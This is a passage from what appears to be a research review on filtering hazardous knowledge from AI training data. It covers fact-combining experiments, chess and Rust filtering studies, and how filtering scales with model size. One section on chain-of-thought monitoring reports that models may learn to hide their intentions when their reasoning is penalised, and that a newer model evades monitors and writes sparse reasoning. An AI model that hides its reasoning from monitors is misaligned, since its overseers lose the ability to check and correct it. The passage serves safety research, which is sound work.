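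The descriptions still had some effect. When Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on replies with more and more vowels, the version already trained on descriptions of Axolotl adopted the style more fully than one that was not. Training on background text may therefore make a skill easier for a model to learn later, even if the model can't make the connection when asked.

### Joining two facts without writing anything down

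In the locations task, training rewards the inference, because a model that has inferred where City 50337 is will predict the next distance better. Training gives less reward for joining two facts from separate documents. A model can learn that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a town called Showing, without inferring where Russ's spouse was born.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on invented families like this one. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. When they had to name the birthplace of someone's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training included such questions and answers about 450 other couples. They usually answered correctly when they could first write down who the spouse was.

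Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this in one of the models, Llama 3 8B. These models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers, so they have to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. Forcing the model to store the facts in that order didn't help, and neither did training it to represent the spouse internally partway through. They suspect that the model represents a name differently when it is the answer to one question than when it is the starting point for another.

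The same model sometimes succeeded when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. It could also combine a new fact with one from pretraining. For example, after learning the favourite programming languages of fictional people, it could sometimes name the creator of a person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly, though it knew the fact from pretraining about 65% of the time.

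Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, argue that a model can combine facts about a person only if its pretraining text already joined facts about that person. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of the people, the corpus also contained statements that joined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best mixture of these statements, a model correctly answered 76% of two-fact questions about people in this group who were absent from the fine-tuning data. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, accuracy stayed at 1–2% with every mixture. Increasing model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters didn't help, and the models failed at three-fact questions about either group.

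If this held for all models, filtering would be much more effective, because the documents a filter removes are often the ones that bring the relevant facts together. For example, a medical filter might delete the warning about grapefruit juice but leave one text about the enzyme and another about the juice. A model like Karmim's would learn the facts in both texts but never connect them.

However, the failure depends on the training data as well as the architecture. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes a small model that could combine some facts but not those it had seen only individually. In a question that joins two facts, the second fact occupies a later position than it does in a statement of its own. The researchers therefore repeated each individual fact in training with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved it to the later position. Accuracy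 on new combinations rose from near zero to complete. The model still needed worked examples of combining other facts, and the method failed if only the held-out facts appeared in the shifted format. The experiment had only 200 invented entities, and real text is less tidy, but ordinary variation in wording might have some of the same effect.

Learning to combine facts without writing out the steps can also take a lot of data, which is the main finding of *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). Karmim and colleagues mention evidence that the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

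Large commercial models have nevertheless become much better at this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that nobody is likely to have written down, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions, the figures were 3.9% and 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

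Part of Gemini's score came from extra computation. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model no new information but more text to process before answering. This raised its accuracy on two-step questions from 46% to 60%. Users can't switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and count any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected and inflated the scores.

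These results suggest that Karmim's rule may apply only to small models. But a large model has read facts like atomic numbers and Nobel laureates many times. When Greenblatt chose better-known facts, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell slightly. A specialist fact that survives in only a few documents would probably be harder to use in this way.

### Working it out when asked

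Written reasoning avoids most of these difficulties. The model recalls one fact, writes it down, and uses the written text to look up the next. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts, then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to search its memory in writing. The model could then draw inferences from separate statements, for example that dogs are warm-blooded because dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. It did about as well on such questions as a model that had all the statements in its prompt.

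The skill also carried over to a second set of facts that wasn't used in the reinforcement learning. Similarly, in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to answer questions about entirely fictional facts got better at answering questions about the real world. Combining facts seems to be a general skill that a model can learn from text about anything, so a filter aimed at one subject will leave it intact.

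Models still struggle with questions that reverse the order of the training text. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model on text that gave invented celebrities' names followed by their descriptions, then asked it to name the celebrity who matched a description. With no chain of facts to follow, the model had to propose names and check whether each fitted. This worked better than answering immediately but much worse than having the text in the prompt, because the model was often wrong when it checked its own facts.

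Practical questions often take this form, since people tend to know what effect they want and ask what produces it. A model trained on text that says what colour each dye plant gives may still have to go through the plants one by one to find a source of blue. If it doesn't recall the right plant, or gets its colour wrong, the search fails.

### Discoveries that a computer can check

Models have also produced knowledge that nobody had written down, so developers couldn't have filtered it out. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, that one of its models had found, and other models have disproved open conjectures in mathematics. If a model can find a flaw that no expert knew about, it might well rediscover something that people worked out decades ago. Rediscovery is easier in one respect, because news stories and histories may reveal that a solution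 exists and roughly what it looks like.

This is the best available evidence that reasoning can replace missing text, but it comes from an unusually favourable kind of problem. The specification of a signature scheme fully determines how the scheme behaves, so a model can test an attack on a computer and, if it fails, try another, many times an hour. Mathematics is similar, since a counterexample that takes months to find may take minutes to check.

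A living cell has no such specification. A model's idea for making yeast grow faster may be chemically sound and still fail because of an enzyme nobody has described. Only an experiment will show this, and the model may not be able to run one.

Suppose a filter has removed five numbers from a recipe, and general science narrows each to four plausible values. That leaves 4⁵, or 1,024, possible recipes. If a laboratory can test only complete recipes, and each test takes a week, trying them all takes nearly 20 years. But if it can test each number separately, it needs at most 20 tests. Reconstruction is therefore much more feasible when failed attempts show what went wrong. It is also more feasible for a user who already has a laboratory and can report the results back to the model.

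The models behind these discoveries were presumably trained on a lot of cryptography and mathematics, too. A filtered model would be more like a mathematician who had to attack HAWK without ever having read about cryptography. That is a much harder problem, and we can't tell from these discoveries whether a model could solve it.

None of this puts biology and chemistry permanently out of reach. Computers can simulate some processes well, and programs now predict the shapes of many proteins whose shapes researchers once had to measure in the laboratory. With each such advance, a model may be able to calculate, by itself or with a tool, some facts that it previously had to read.

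### Principles, measurements and know-how

How much a filter achieves depends on the kind of knowledge it removes. Bread-making involves several kinds. Anyone who knows the equation for fermentation can calculate that 180 grams of glucose yield at most 88 grams of carbon dioxide, the gas that makes dough rise. How quickly a particular strain of yeast produces that gas at 30 °C is a contingent fact, meaning that someone has to measure it because no equation gives it. An experienced baker can also tell by touch when dough has risen enough, a skill people usually learn from other bakers because it is hard to put into words.

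If a filter deleted every statement of the 88-gram figure, a model that knew some chemistry would still recover it with a line of arithmetic. Deleting every measurement of the yeast would be more effective, because the model could then only guess. Filtering would hardly affect whether a model learns the baker's touch, because little of it was ever in the corpus, and whatever general advice exists about handling dough would remain in recipes for other things.

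Filters should therefore be most useful when a dangerous capability depends on measured facts that appear in few places. They protect much less against a capability that follows from textbook principles. If the main obstacle is know-how, a model trained on the full corpus may not help much either, and the filter adds little protection. A capable model might still help a novice work out why an attempt failed.

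A filter can hide some measured facts much better than others, because a model may be able to infer a removed measurement from related ones. For example, the liquids heptane, octane and nonane have seven, eight and nine carbon atoms. Heptane boils at about 98 °C and nonane at 151 °C, so a model that had never read octane's boiling point could average the two and guess about 125 °C, which is close to the true figure of 126 °C.

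The same method fails for freezing points. Heptane freezes at about −91 °C and nonane at −54 °C, which suggests −72 °C for octane, but octane freezes at −57 °C. Molecules with an even number of carbon atoms pack differently from those with an odd number. A model that had read about this effect could make a better guess. Otherwise, it would have no way to tell that its boiling point estimate was good but its freezing point estimate was off by 15 degrees.

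Today's filters remove text by subject, so they treat a derivation from first principles and a table of hard-to-obtain measurements the same way if both contain the same terms. A developer that wanted to keep more of the useful science could focus on removing the measurements, and would lose little protection if the model could redo the derivations itself. Removing the derivations might also matter for a weaker model, so the developer would have to judge before training whether the model will be able to redo them.

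### Whether a monitor would see the reasoning

The two-fact experiments partly support Rathi and Radford's view that long reasoning gives monitors more to detect. A model that can't connect facts internally has to write out the intermediate steps, which a classifier can read. But if the model learned the inference during training, as in the Paris experiment, it doesn't need to write those steps, so the classifier has nothing extra to read.

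*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be in readable language, and it must match the computation that produces the answer. The monitor must recognise harmful behaviour, and do so better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. Training can undermine these conditions. For instance, if a developer penalises certain content in the reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions and continue the same behaviour.

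Developers' reports suggest that the conditions are getting harder to meet. OpenAI disclosed that monitors are substantially less able to follow the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and that the model can do far more tasks with no written reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. According to The Stack, Astra often writes shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes writes almost none. OpenAI was confident that architectural changes hadn't caused this, and linked it to the model's growing ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning.

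The loss may matter less for reconstruction than for other kinds of misuse. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and takes this to suggest that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Its findings also come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor. Working out a removed procedure from general science would presumably take many steps, and Greenblatt's models did little better than guessing at four steps. But the gap between what models can do and what such a task requires has shrunk quickly, and a user who is missing only one fact may need an inference of only two or three steps.

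Long reasoning can also be hard to classify. A model that reconstructs a removed fact from adjacent text writes mostly about ordinary biochemistry, in sentences much like those the filter let through as harmless. A monitor that looks for hazardous terms might find nothing to flag until the model states its conclusion. To catch the inference earlier, the monitor would have to predict the conclusion, which might require the same knowledge that the developer removed from the model.

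## How far general progress replaces withheld training data

Marosi and Antal measured how much of an individual filtered-out skill a model still learns from the rest of its corpus. They tested models of chess, the board game Othello, molecules written as text, nested brackets and web pages, and studied chess in the most detail.

### Thinning a skill's examples

Marosi and Antal mostly used *target thinning* instead of deleting text. A target is a token that the model learns to predict. Thinning keeps a fraction *f* of a skill's targets and drops the others from the loss. The model still reads the dropped tokens but is not trained to predict them.

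The chess models were trained on games from the website Lichess, with one token per move. In about 7% of positions, the player to move was in check and had to move the king, capture the attacking piece or block the attack. A model with *f* = 0.1 learned from a tenth of these replies, and one with *f* = 0 learned from none. Marosi and Antal scored each model by dividing the probability it gave to legal replies by the total probability it gave to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack.

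Most skills improve as training goes on, so models were compared at the same *background loss*, a measure of general progress taken on held-out text outside the thinned targets. To score 0.70, a model with 9.7 million parameters that kept 10% of the replies needed a background loss 0.40 nats lower than a model that kept them all. Dropping targets at random at the same rate caused no such delay. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, keeping 10% of the replies caused a delay of 0.29 to 0.49 nats that hardly depended on model size.

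### A formula for the deficit

The formula uses the odds of a legal reply, which are its probability divided by the probability of an unsafe move. Suppose that in some position a model trained with none of the replies has odds of 3, while a model trained with all of them has odds of 23 at the same background loss. The rest of the corpus then contributes 3 and the replies contribute 20. Corpus support, written τ, is the ratio of these contributions, here 3/20, or 0.15.

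Marosi and Antal assume that a prediction works like a weighted count of the training examples that the model represents in the same way. If the developer keeps half of the replies, they count half as much, and the odds should be 3 plus half of 20, or 13. In units of what all the replies add, a thinned model has *f* + τ and a fully trained one has 1 + τ. The difference between their log odds (the natural logarithms of the odds) is therefore

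shift = ln((*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)).

To test this, they calculated τ from one model with all the replies and one with none, then predicted the scores of models with only some of the replies, without fitting anything to those scores. For 15 models with 9.7 million parameters, the typical error was 0.039 logits (units of log odds), or about 4% in the odds. For four models with 64 million parameters, it was 0.089 logits. Leaving corpus support out of the formula raised the errors to 0.92 and 1.59 logits.

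As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, corpus support fell from about 0.15 to 0.015, even though the models trained without the replies to check improved at answering it. Their odds, pooled over all test positions, grew by about half, while those of the fully trained models grew fivefold.

### What a missed 2% does

Suppose a filter misses 2% of a skill's examples, so *f* = 0.02. The table uses invented odds that match the measured values of corpus support. For simplicity, the odds of the model with no examples stay at 3.

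| | Early (τ = 0.15) | Later (τ = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds with no examples | 3 | 3 |
| Odds with 2% of the examples | 3.4 | 7 |
| Odds with all the examples | 23 | 203 |
| Shift if the filter misses nothing | −2.04 | −4.21 |
| Shift if the filter misses 2% | −1.91 | −3.37 |

The deficit widens with progress whether or not the filter misses anything. But the missed 2% also matters more as progress continues, because it is 2% of a much larger contribution. It raises the probability of a legal reply from 75% to 77% early on, and from 75% to 88% later.

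This illustration comes from chess and applies to single positions. Scores pooled over many positions move only 0.55 to 0.67 times as much, because a shift in log odds has little effect where a model is already nearly certain. The closest real cases are two 64-million-parameter models whose training data kept 3% and 1% of the replies. Their pooled scores were 1.88 and 2.12 logits below those of a fully trained model. The formula predicted slightly smaller gaps of 1.75 and 2.02.

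The fraction *f* is how common the examples are in the filtered corpus relative to the original, which can differ from the share that a filter misses. The two are almost equal for a rare subject, but most chess games contain a check. If 98% of those games are removed and replaced with games that passed the filter, replies to check are still 26% as common as before. Marosi and Antal also found that filtering whole games produced only 78–87% of the delay that thinning did at the same *f*.

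### Good moves that ignore the check

The 64-million-parameter model trained without replies to check put 48% of its probability on illegal moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. Among the legal replies, the model trained without them still gave the highest probability to the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had apparently learned from ordinary positions which moves are good, but not that a check rules most of them out.

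Training on the missing replies mainly corrected the second problem. Within the first million tokens, about a third of the probability shifted from moves that ignored the check, mostly to king moves. The model's ranking of the legal replies didn't change.

Thinning leaves the replies in the text, so a model might learn something just from reading them. Models trained only on games without a check had no replies in their training text, yet the legal reply they rated most probable matched the player's in 65–68% of games. Always picking the most common legal reply would have matched in only 40.5%. But these models gave legal replies only 45–52% of their total probability, compared with 85–91% for fully trained models.

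Other evidence suggests that chess models learn rules they can apply in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a 270-million-parameter model consistently chose valid moves in situations very different from its training data.

Learning one kind of reply to check did not help with another, though. Marosi and Antal took the smallest model trained on chess games without a check and trained it further on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. The probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90% in new positions with a knight check. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%, the same change as after training on ordinary moves. Training on examples of blocks instead raised it to 89% in those positions. This was a single small model,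 but the result suggests that text a filter misses on one hazardous topic may do little to help a model with another.

The molecular models had learned much less of their missing skill. They trained on SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters and marks a ring by putting the same digit after the two atoms that bond to close it. Benzene, for example, is c1ccccc1. A model trained without the closing digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004 and usually wrote another atom instead. After two training steps with the closing digits restored, the probability was 0.36. Those steps covered about 66,000 tokens, which would contain roughly 3,400 ring closures.

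Every legal reply to a check is also an ordinary chess move, so a model can learn a lot about good replies from other positions. It can't learn a molecule's closing digit from the rest of the molecule in the same way. How much a model learns about a subject removed from its training data may similarly depend on whether the subject combines ordinary laboratory steps in a new way or consists of something that appears nowhere else.

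### What the missing examples cost later

Marosi and Antal restored the missing replies to check at different points in training and continued until the model assigned 60% of its probability to legal moves when in check. They then compared the number of tokens this took with the number a new model of the same size needed to reach 60% from scratch. From the most advanced checkpoints, the models needed at most 0.10–0.78% as many tokens as new models. At 0.25%, a model with 64 million parameters would need about 270,000 tokens, including about 19,000 replies to check.

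These percentages make the task look a little easier than it was. The researchers had saved the models' parameters but not the running statistics that the training procedure uses to set the size of each update. They rebuilt these statistics with 50 steps of training without the missing replies, and counting those steps raises the percentages to 3.1–7.5%. The 60% level is also modest. The most advanced 64-million-parameter model was at 44% before it saw any of the missing replies, and fully trained models of that size reached about 91% on the first check of a game.

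The number of tokens needed, relative to training from scratch, fell steeply as the models progressed. This table shows that number as a percentage, with the amount of text the model had been trained on before the replies returned in brackets.

| Model size | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 24.0% (77 million tokens) | 10.6% (145 million) | 0.8% (619 million) |
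| 24 million | 11.3% (85 million) | 3.5% (146 million) | 0.7% (390 million) |
| 64 million | 10.9% (97 million) | 0.9% (193 million) | 0.2% (644 million) |

A model might learn any new rule faster after more training, so Marosi and Antal added a control rule, made by scrambling the move labels in one fixed way. It had the same statistical structure as the true rule but no connection to chess. Models trained from scratch learned both rules about equally fast, but the partly trained checkpoints needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true one.

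The control also helps to separate the effect of general training from that of chess knowledge. At the late checkpoint of the smallest model, general training had cut the tokens needed to learn the scrambled rule, which is arbitrary, to roughly a tenth of the number needed from scratch. Because the model also knew chess, the true rule took only about a thirteenth as many tokens as the scrambled one. If this carried over to hazardous biology, a model trained on more biology would need less of the missing text. More training on text of any kind would also reduce the amount needed, but by less.

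Text that a filter misses leaves a model more capable at the outset, and it also reduces the training needed to add the rest of the skill later. At the same background loss, models that had kept 3% of the replies needed only a quarter as much later training as models that had kept none, though only two models had kept 3%.

Removing related positions had the opposite effect. When Marosi and Antal dropped the targets in positions where the king was not in check but an otherwise possible move would expose it, corpus support fell by 63%. Dropping random groups of positions reduced it by 19% or 33%, roughly in line with the number dropped. This is some evidence for filtering text by its influence on a skill.

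Filtering still left the chess models much harder to retrain than unlearning did. A model that had never learned the skill needed 5–20 times as many tokens as one that had learned and then lost it, when both started from the same probability of legal moves. Some of the unlearned models recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of training on other positions, while the filtered models barely changed.

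A model's score on the missing skill was a poor predictor of how much data it would need to learn that skill. Among models that scored close to the minimum, the score correctly predicted which of two models would need more data only 53% of the time, close to chance. A better predictor was the performance of a comparison model trained on the examples from the start, measured at the same background loss, which gave the right order 85% of the time. In chess and web text, the data needed fell about tenfold for every logit by which the comparison model exceeded the required level. In the molecular notation, it fell about fourfold. A failed test of hazardous knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how much text an attacker would need, and the better measure requires training a comparison model on the hazardous text.

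### Capitals and a programming language

The largest models had 7 billion parameters and trained on web text. In one test, Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for the names of countries' capitals, then restored it at six points in training. When they restored it at the last point, two models reached a modest level of recall with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that a fully trained model had needed. When they restored it at any of the three earliest points, neither model reached that level in the time allowed. From the last point, learning a scrambled assignment of capitals to countries took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one, so the models had evidently learned something about the right pairs.

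In the test most like ordinary filtering, the researchers removed documents about the programming language Rust until their share of the training data fell to 3% of its original level. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Training then continued on unfiltered web text. To halve the gap, the filtered model took 2.1% as many tokens as the unfiltered one had taken to become equally accurate. Closing three quarters of the gap took 3.4% as many, and closing nine tenths took 13%.

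But the 2.1% counts only the 21,000 or so tokens of Rust that were added to close half of the gap. It leaves out the roughly 259,000 tokens that had already passed the filter. Counting both, the filtered model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy, so it learned about 3.6 times faster rather than the roughly fifty times that 2.1% implies.

The filtered model also took much longer to recover the ability to write working code than the ability to predict terms. Before the unfiltered text was restored to training, 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 126 million further tokens, it had closed more than three quarters of the gap in term accuracy, but only 20% of its programs compiled. After 500 million tokens, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model trained on the same additional text. A measure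 based on predicting the next word could therefore greatly overstate how close a filtered model is to practical competence.

Marosi and Antal contrast these results with the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues, which resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. They point out that this was only 0.055% of those models' pretraining tokens, whereas their Rust model trained on an additional 13%. However, the 300 million tokens were about the removed subject, while Rust made up only about 0.2% of the unfiltered web text used to train the Rust model further. That model recovered most of its skill after roughly 1.1 million tokens of Rust, less than a two-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, so the amount of fine-tuning doesn't explain why the earlier models resisted it. Hazardous biology may be harder to learn than a programming language that resembles others in the corpus,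 and the Rust model also had the advantage of the text that the filter left in.

### The fit outside chess

With no fitted parameter, the formula's prediction for capitals was off by 0.14 logits. That is less than the difference between two models trained in the same way, so the prediction was about as accurate as the data allowed. But Marosi and Antal tested the formula on capitals at only one retained fraction, 30%.

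The prediction was less accurate elsewhere. The error was 0.26 logits for subject-verb agreement in web text, 0.71 for a forced pass in Othello and 0.80 for closing rings in molecules. For one bracket-matching skill it was 1.7, meaning the predicted odds were off by a factor of more than five. Marosi and Antal could reduce all of these errors to between 0.10 and 0.42 logits by fitting two parameters to the thinned models. The general shape therefore carries over, but a developer can't reliably predict the size of the deficit from two models alone.

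The formula also underestimated the deficit by 0.24–0.50 logits for all three skills on which the never-trained model had no competence. One possible reason is that the formula assumes a model represents each position the same way regardless of how many of the skill's examples it trained on. If predicting the rest of the corpus doesn't require tracking open rings, a model may represent them poorly until it has seen enough closures. A few documents that a filter misses on a truly unfamiliar subject might then teach a model less than the formula implies.

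### Whether narrow skills can stand for hazardous science

Responding to check in chess is one rule with a fixed definition, and it came up in 7% of positions. A hazardous field contains many facts and procedures, each much rarer, and some depend on measurements that can't be predicted from any rule. Corpus support may differ for each fact or procedure, so a single value for a field such as virology would hide the most important differences. Responding to check is also closer to applying familiar moves under a new restriction than to out-of-context reasoning.

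The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it removes a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. If the same is true of narrow skills, the chess results may understate how well filtering would work against a whole science. The Rust experiment covered a broader subject, but programming languages have enough in common that a model can learn much of one from the others.

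The closest test in real biology used protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. As the unfiltered models got larger, their predictions for viral proteins improved. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Increasing model size thus replaced only part of the missing viral data.

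Harmless data could replace more of the withheld data when it was used to train the model directly on the task. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model with 3 billion parameters on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins, but only 33% on a separate set of viral tests. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind. A developer who tests a filtered model only before fine-tuning would miss this gain.

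When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the effect was largely limited to those families, which suggests that learning about one group of viruses did little for predictions about others. They caution that these prediction tests measure capability on viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

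Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more computation and more tokens to recover the lost performance, although they improved faster with each step. The apparent contradiction with the chess study can be explained by the different targets. Maiwald and colleagues required each filtered model to match an unfiltered model of the same size, a standard that rises as models grow, while Marosi and Antal kept the required level fixed.

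*DETER* also measured recovery against an unfiltered model of the same size, using medicine as the removed subject. To recover, the filtered models needed about 130,000 tokens of medical text at 113 million parameters and 100,000 at about 1 billion, so the number fell only slightly while the models grew ninefold. The paper cautions that results for medicine don't establish the same trend for hazardous capabilities. For an attacker who needs help with a particular task, a fixed level of performance is usually a more relevant standard than comparison with an unfiltered model.

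## Whether filtering gains or loses strength as models grow

Researchers have measured whether filtering gets stronger as models grow in different ways. One measure is the gap in performance on the removed subject between a filtered model and an unfiltered model of the same size. Another is the filtered model's absolute ability in that subject. A third is how much text or compute it would take to train the missing ability back in.

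The loss gap, the filtered model's capabilities and the compute needed to restore what it lacks can all increase as models grow. In the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, the gap in loss on viral proteins grew from 0.006 nats at 8 million parameters to 0.173 nats at 3 billion. Larger filtered models were still better at predicting the effects of viral mutations, and restoring what they lacked took more compute. The same results could support the conclusion that filtering had become more effective or that filtered models had become more capable of what the developer wanted to prevent.

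### Medicine in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford measured the gap between filtered and unfiltered models at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on educational web pages, using roughly the best amount of text for its size. At each size, they trained one model without filtering and three with it. One of the filtered models never saw the medical documents, one had the medical tokens blanked out, and one saw those tokens but was not trained to predict them.

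The compute slowdown is calculated by comparing each filtered model with a curve of the unfiltered models' medical loss against training compute, drawn with straight lines between the points on logarithmic scales. The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for blanking out medical tokens.

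These numbers can be roughly converted to model sizes by assuming that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and that the best amount of text is about 20 tokens per parameter. By this estimate, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model with blanked-out tokens did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million. Because 22 million is well below 61 million, the exact figure of 7,000 depends on the lower end of the loss curve.

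The largest models also took two medical exams, and those with either kind of filter scored near chance. A judging model rated the token-filtered models' free-form answers to medical questions correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Asked how adults get botulism, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model linked botulism to contaminated food but named the wrong microbes. Even without filtering, smaller models did too poorly on such tests to show an effect, so the evidence that the gap widens with size comes from loss alone.

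The slowdown also depends heavily on the classifier. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier agreed with their reference labels 89% of the time, and they made it worse by flipping its labels at random. Flipping a share *r* of the labels makes 0.89*r* + 0.11(1 − *r*) of them wrong, since a flip spoils a correct label but fixes an incorrect one. Flipping a tenth of them, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the first additional errors reduced the slowdown most. A developer whose classifier is slightly worse than theirs could therefore get a much smaller slowdown. Real errors are also more harmful than random ones, since a real classifier may miss the same topic every time.

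Rathi and Radford also tested their claim that a low enough threshold can make up for a poor classifier. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data from which filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters came closer to the goal of making medical predictions poor while keeping other predictions good. At these sizes, those filters still worsened predictions on other subjects, so the claim partly depends on the trend continuing in larger models.

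Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the slowdown about ten times smaller. This result suggests that filtering only the last phase of training is not enough, because models still learn a good deal from hazardous text early in training, even though they retain more of the text they train on later.

Getting good labels may also become harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford's reference labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. Rathi and Radford simulated this by training a stronger classifier on labels from a weaker one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weaker one at labelling tokens but did worse at labelling whole documents. A shortage of expert labels may therefore harm token filtering less than document filtering.

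### What a slowdown of 7,000 would mean for a larger model

A constant slowdown delays progress on the removed subject but doesn't stop it. Suppose the slowdown stayed at 7,000 and a developer trained a filtered model with 10²⁵ operations, about 25,000 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model used. The filtered model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations (10²⁵ / 7,000). By the rule above, that unfiltered model would have about 3.5 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as any model in their study. With ten times as much compute, the filtered model would match an unfiltered one of about 11 billion parameters.

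The slowdown grew with scale in the experiments, so assuming a constant one is pessimistic. Suppose the unfiltered models' medical loss falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−α</sup>, where *C* is training compute, and the filtered models' loss falls more slowly, in proportion to *C*<sup>−β</sup>. The compute of the unfiltered model that matches a filtered one then grows as *C*<sup>β/α</sup>, and the slowdown grows as *C*<sup>1 − β/α</sup>. If β is above zero but below α, both rise with *C*, so the filtered model improves even as it falls further behind the unfiltered one.

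The table starts from Rathi and Radford's largest model and extends the curves to 10²⁵ operations with three invented values of β/α.

| β/α | Slowdown at 10²⁵ operations | Compute of the matching unfiltered model | Size of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5 billion parameters |
| 0.5 | 1.1 million | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 270 million |
| 0 | 180 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 22 million |

The last row is the only one where the filtered model makes no progress on medicine, because the slowdown there grows as fast as compute. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, by contrast, kept improving on medical text, but with a smaller exponent than the unfiltered ones.

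Two models with the same medical loss may also differ in what they can do. The filtered model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have about as much medical knowledge as the small unfiltered one but would reason far better about everything else. It could probably make better use of that limited knowledge, and of any medical text a user gave it. The size of the matching unfiltered model may therefore understate what the filtered model could do for a capable user.

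### Whether the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford think a "U-shaped" reversal is possible. It could come from leaked samples, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in the model's prompt. If a filtered model were learning from leaked samples, its medical loss would begin to fall faster than the trend among smaller filtered models predicted.

That graph might not show learning from the prompt, because researchers measure loss on medical text without giving the model anything helpful to read. Filtering could appear to get stronger as models grow, even while the filtered models became more useful to people with a search tool. To detect this, researchers would have to test models of several sizes with and without the missing text in the prompt.

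The document-filtered models showed no sign that leaked text weakens filtering as models grow. Their slowdown increased with each step up in size to 1.8 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on more leaked text. This doesn't refute the argument from data poisoning, which is about larger corpora and more capable models.

Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Those tests would also need realistic gaps in the labels, because a reversal caused by leaked text can't appear if no text leaks.

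### The same trend up to 5 billion parameters

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the range of model sizes tested to 5 billion parameters. They mainly wanted a cheaper substitute for filtering. With filtering, a developer who wants to give some users access to virology knowledge and others to cybersecurity knowledge would normally have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects. Their method, GRAM, builds on selective gradient masking by reserving a small module in every layer for each sensitive subject, so the developer can switch off any module a user shouldn't have.

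To see how closely this imitates filtering, the researchers trained filtered models at seven sizes, starting from 50 million parameters. They increased the amount of text in proportion to model size and kept sensitive text at 1% of the amount of general text. The filtered models' training data included virology but left out papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase.

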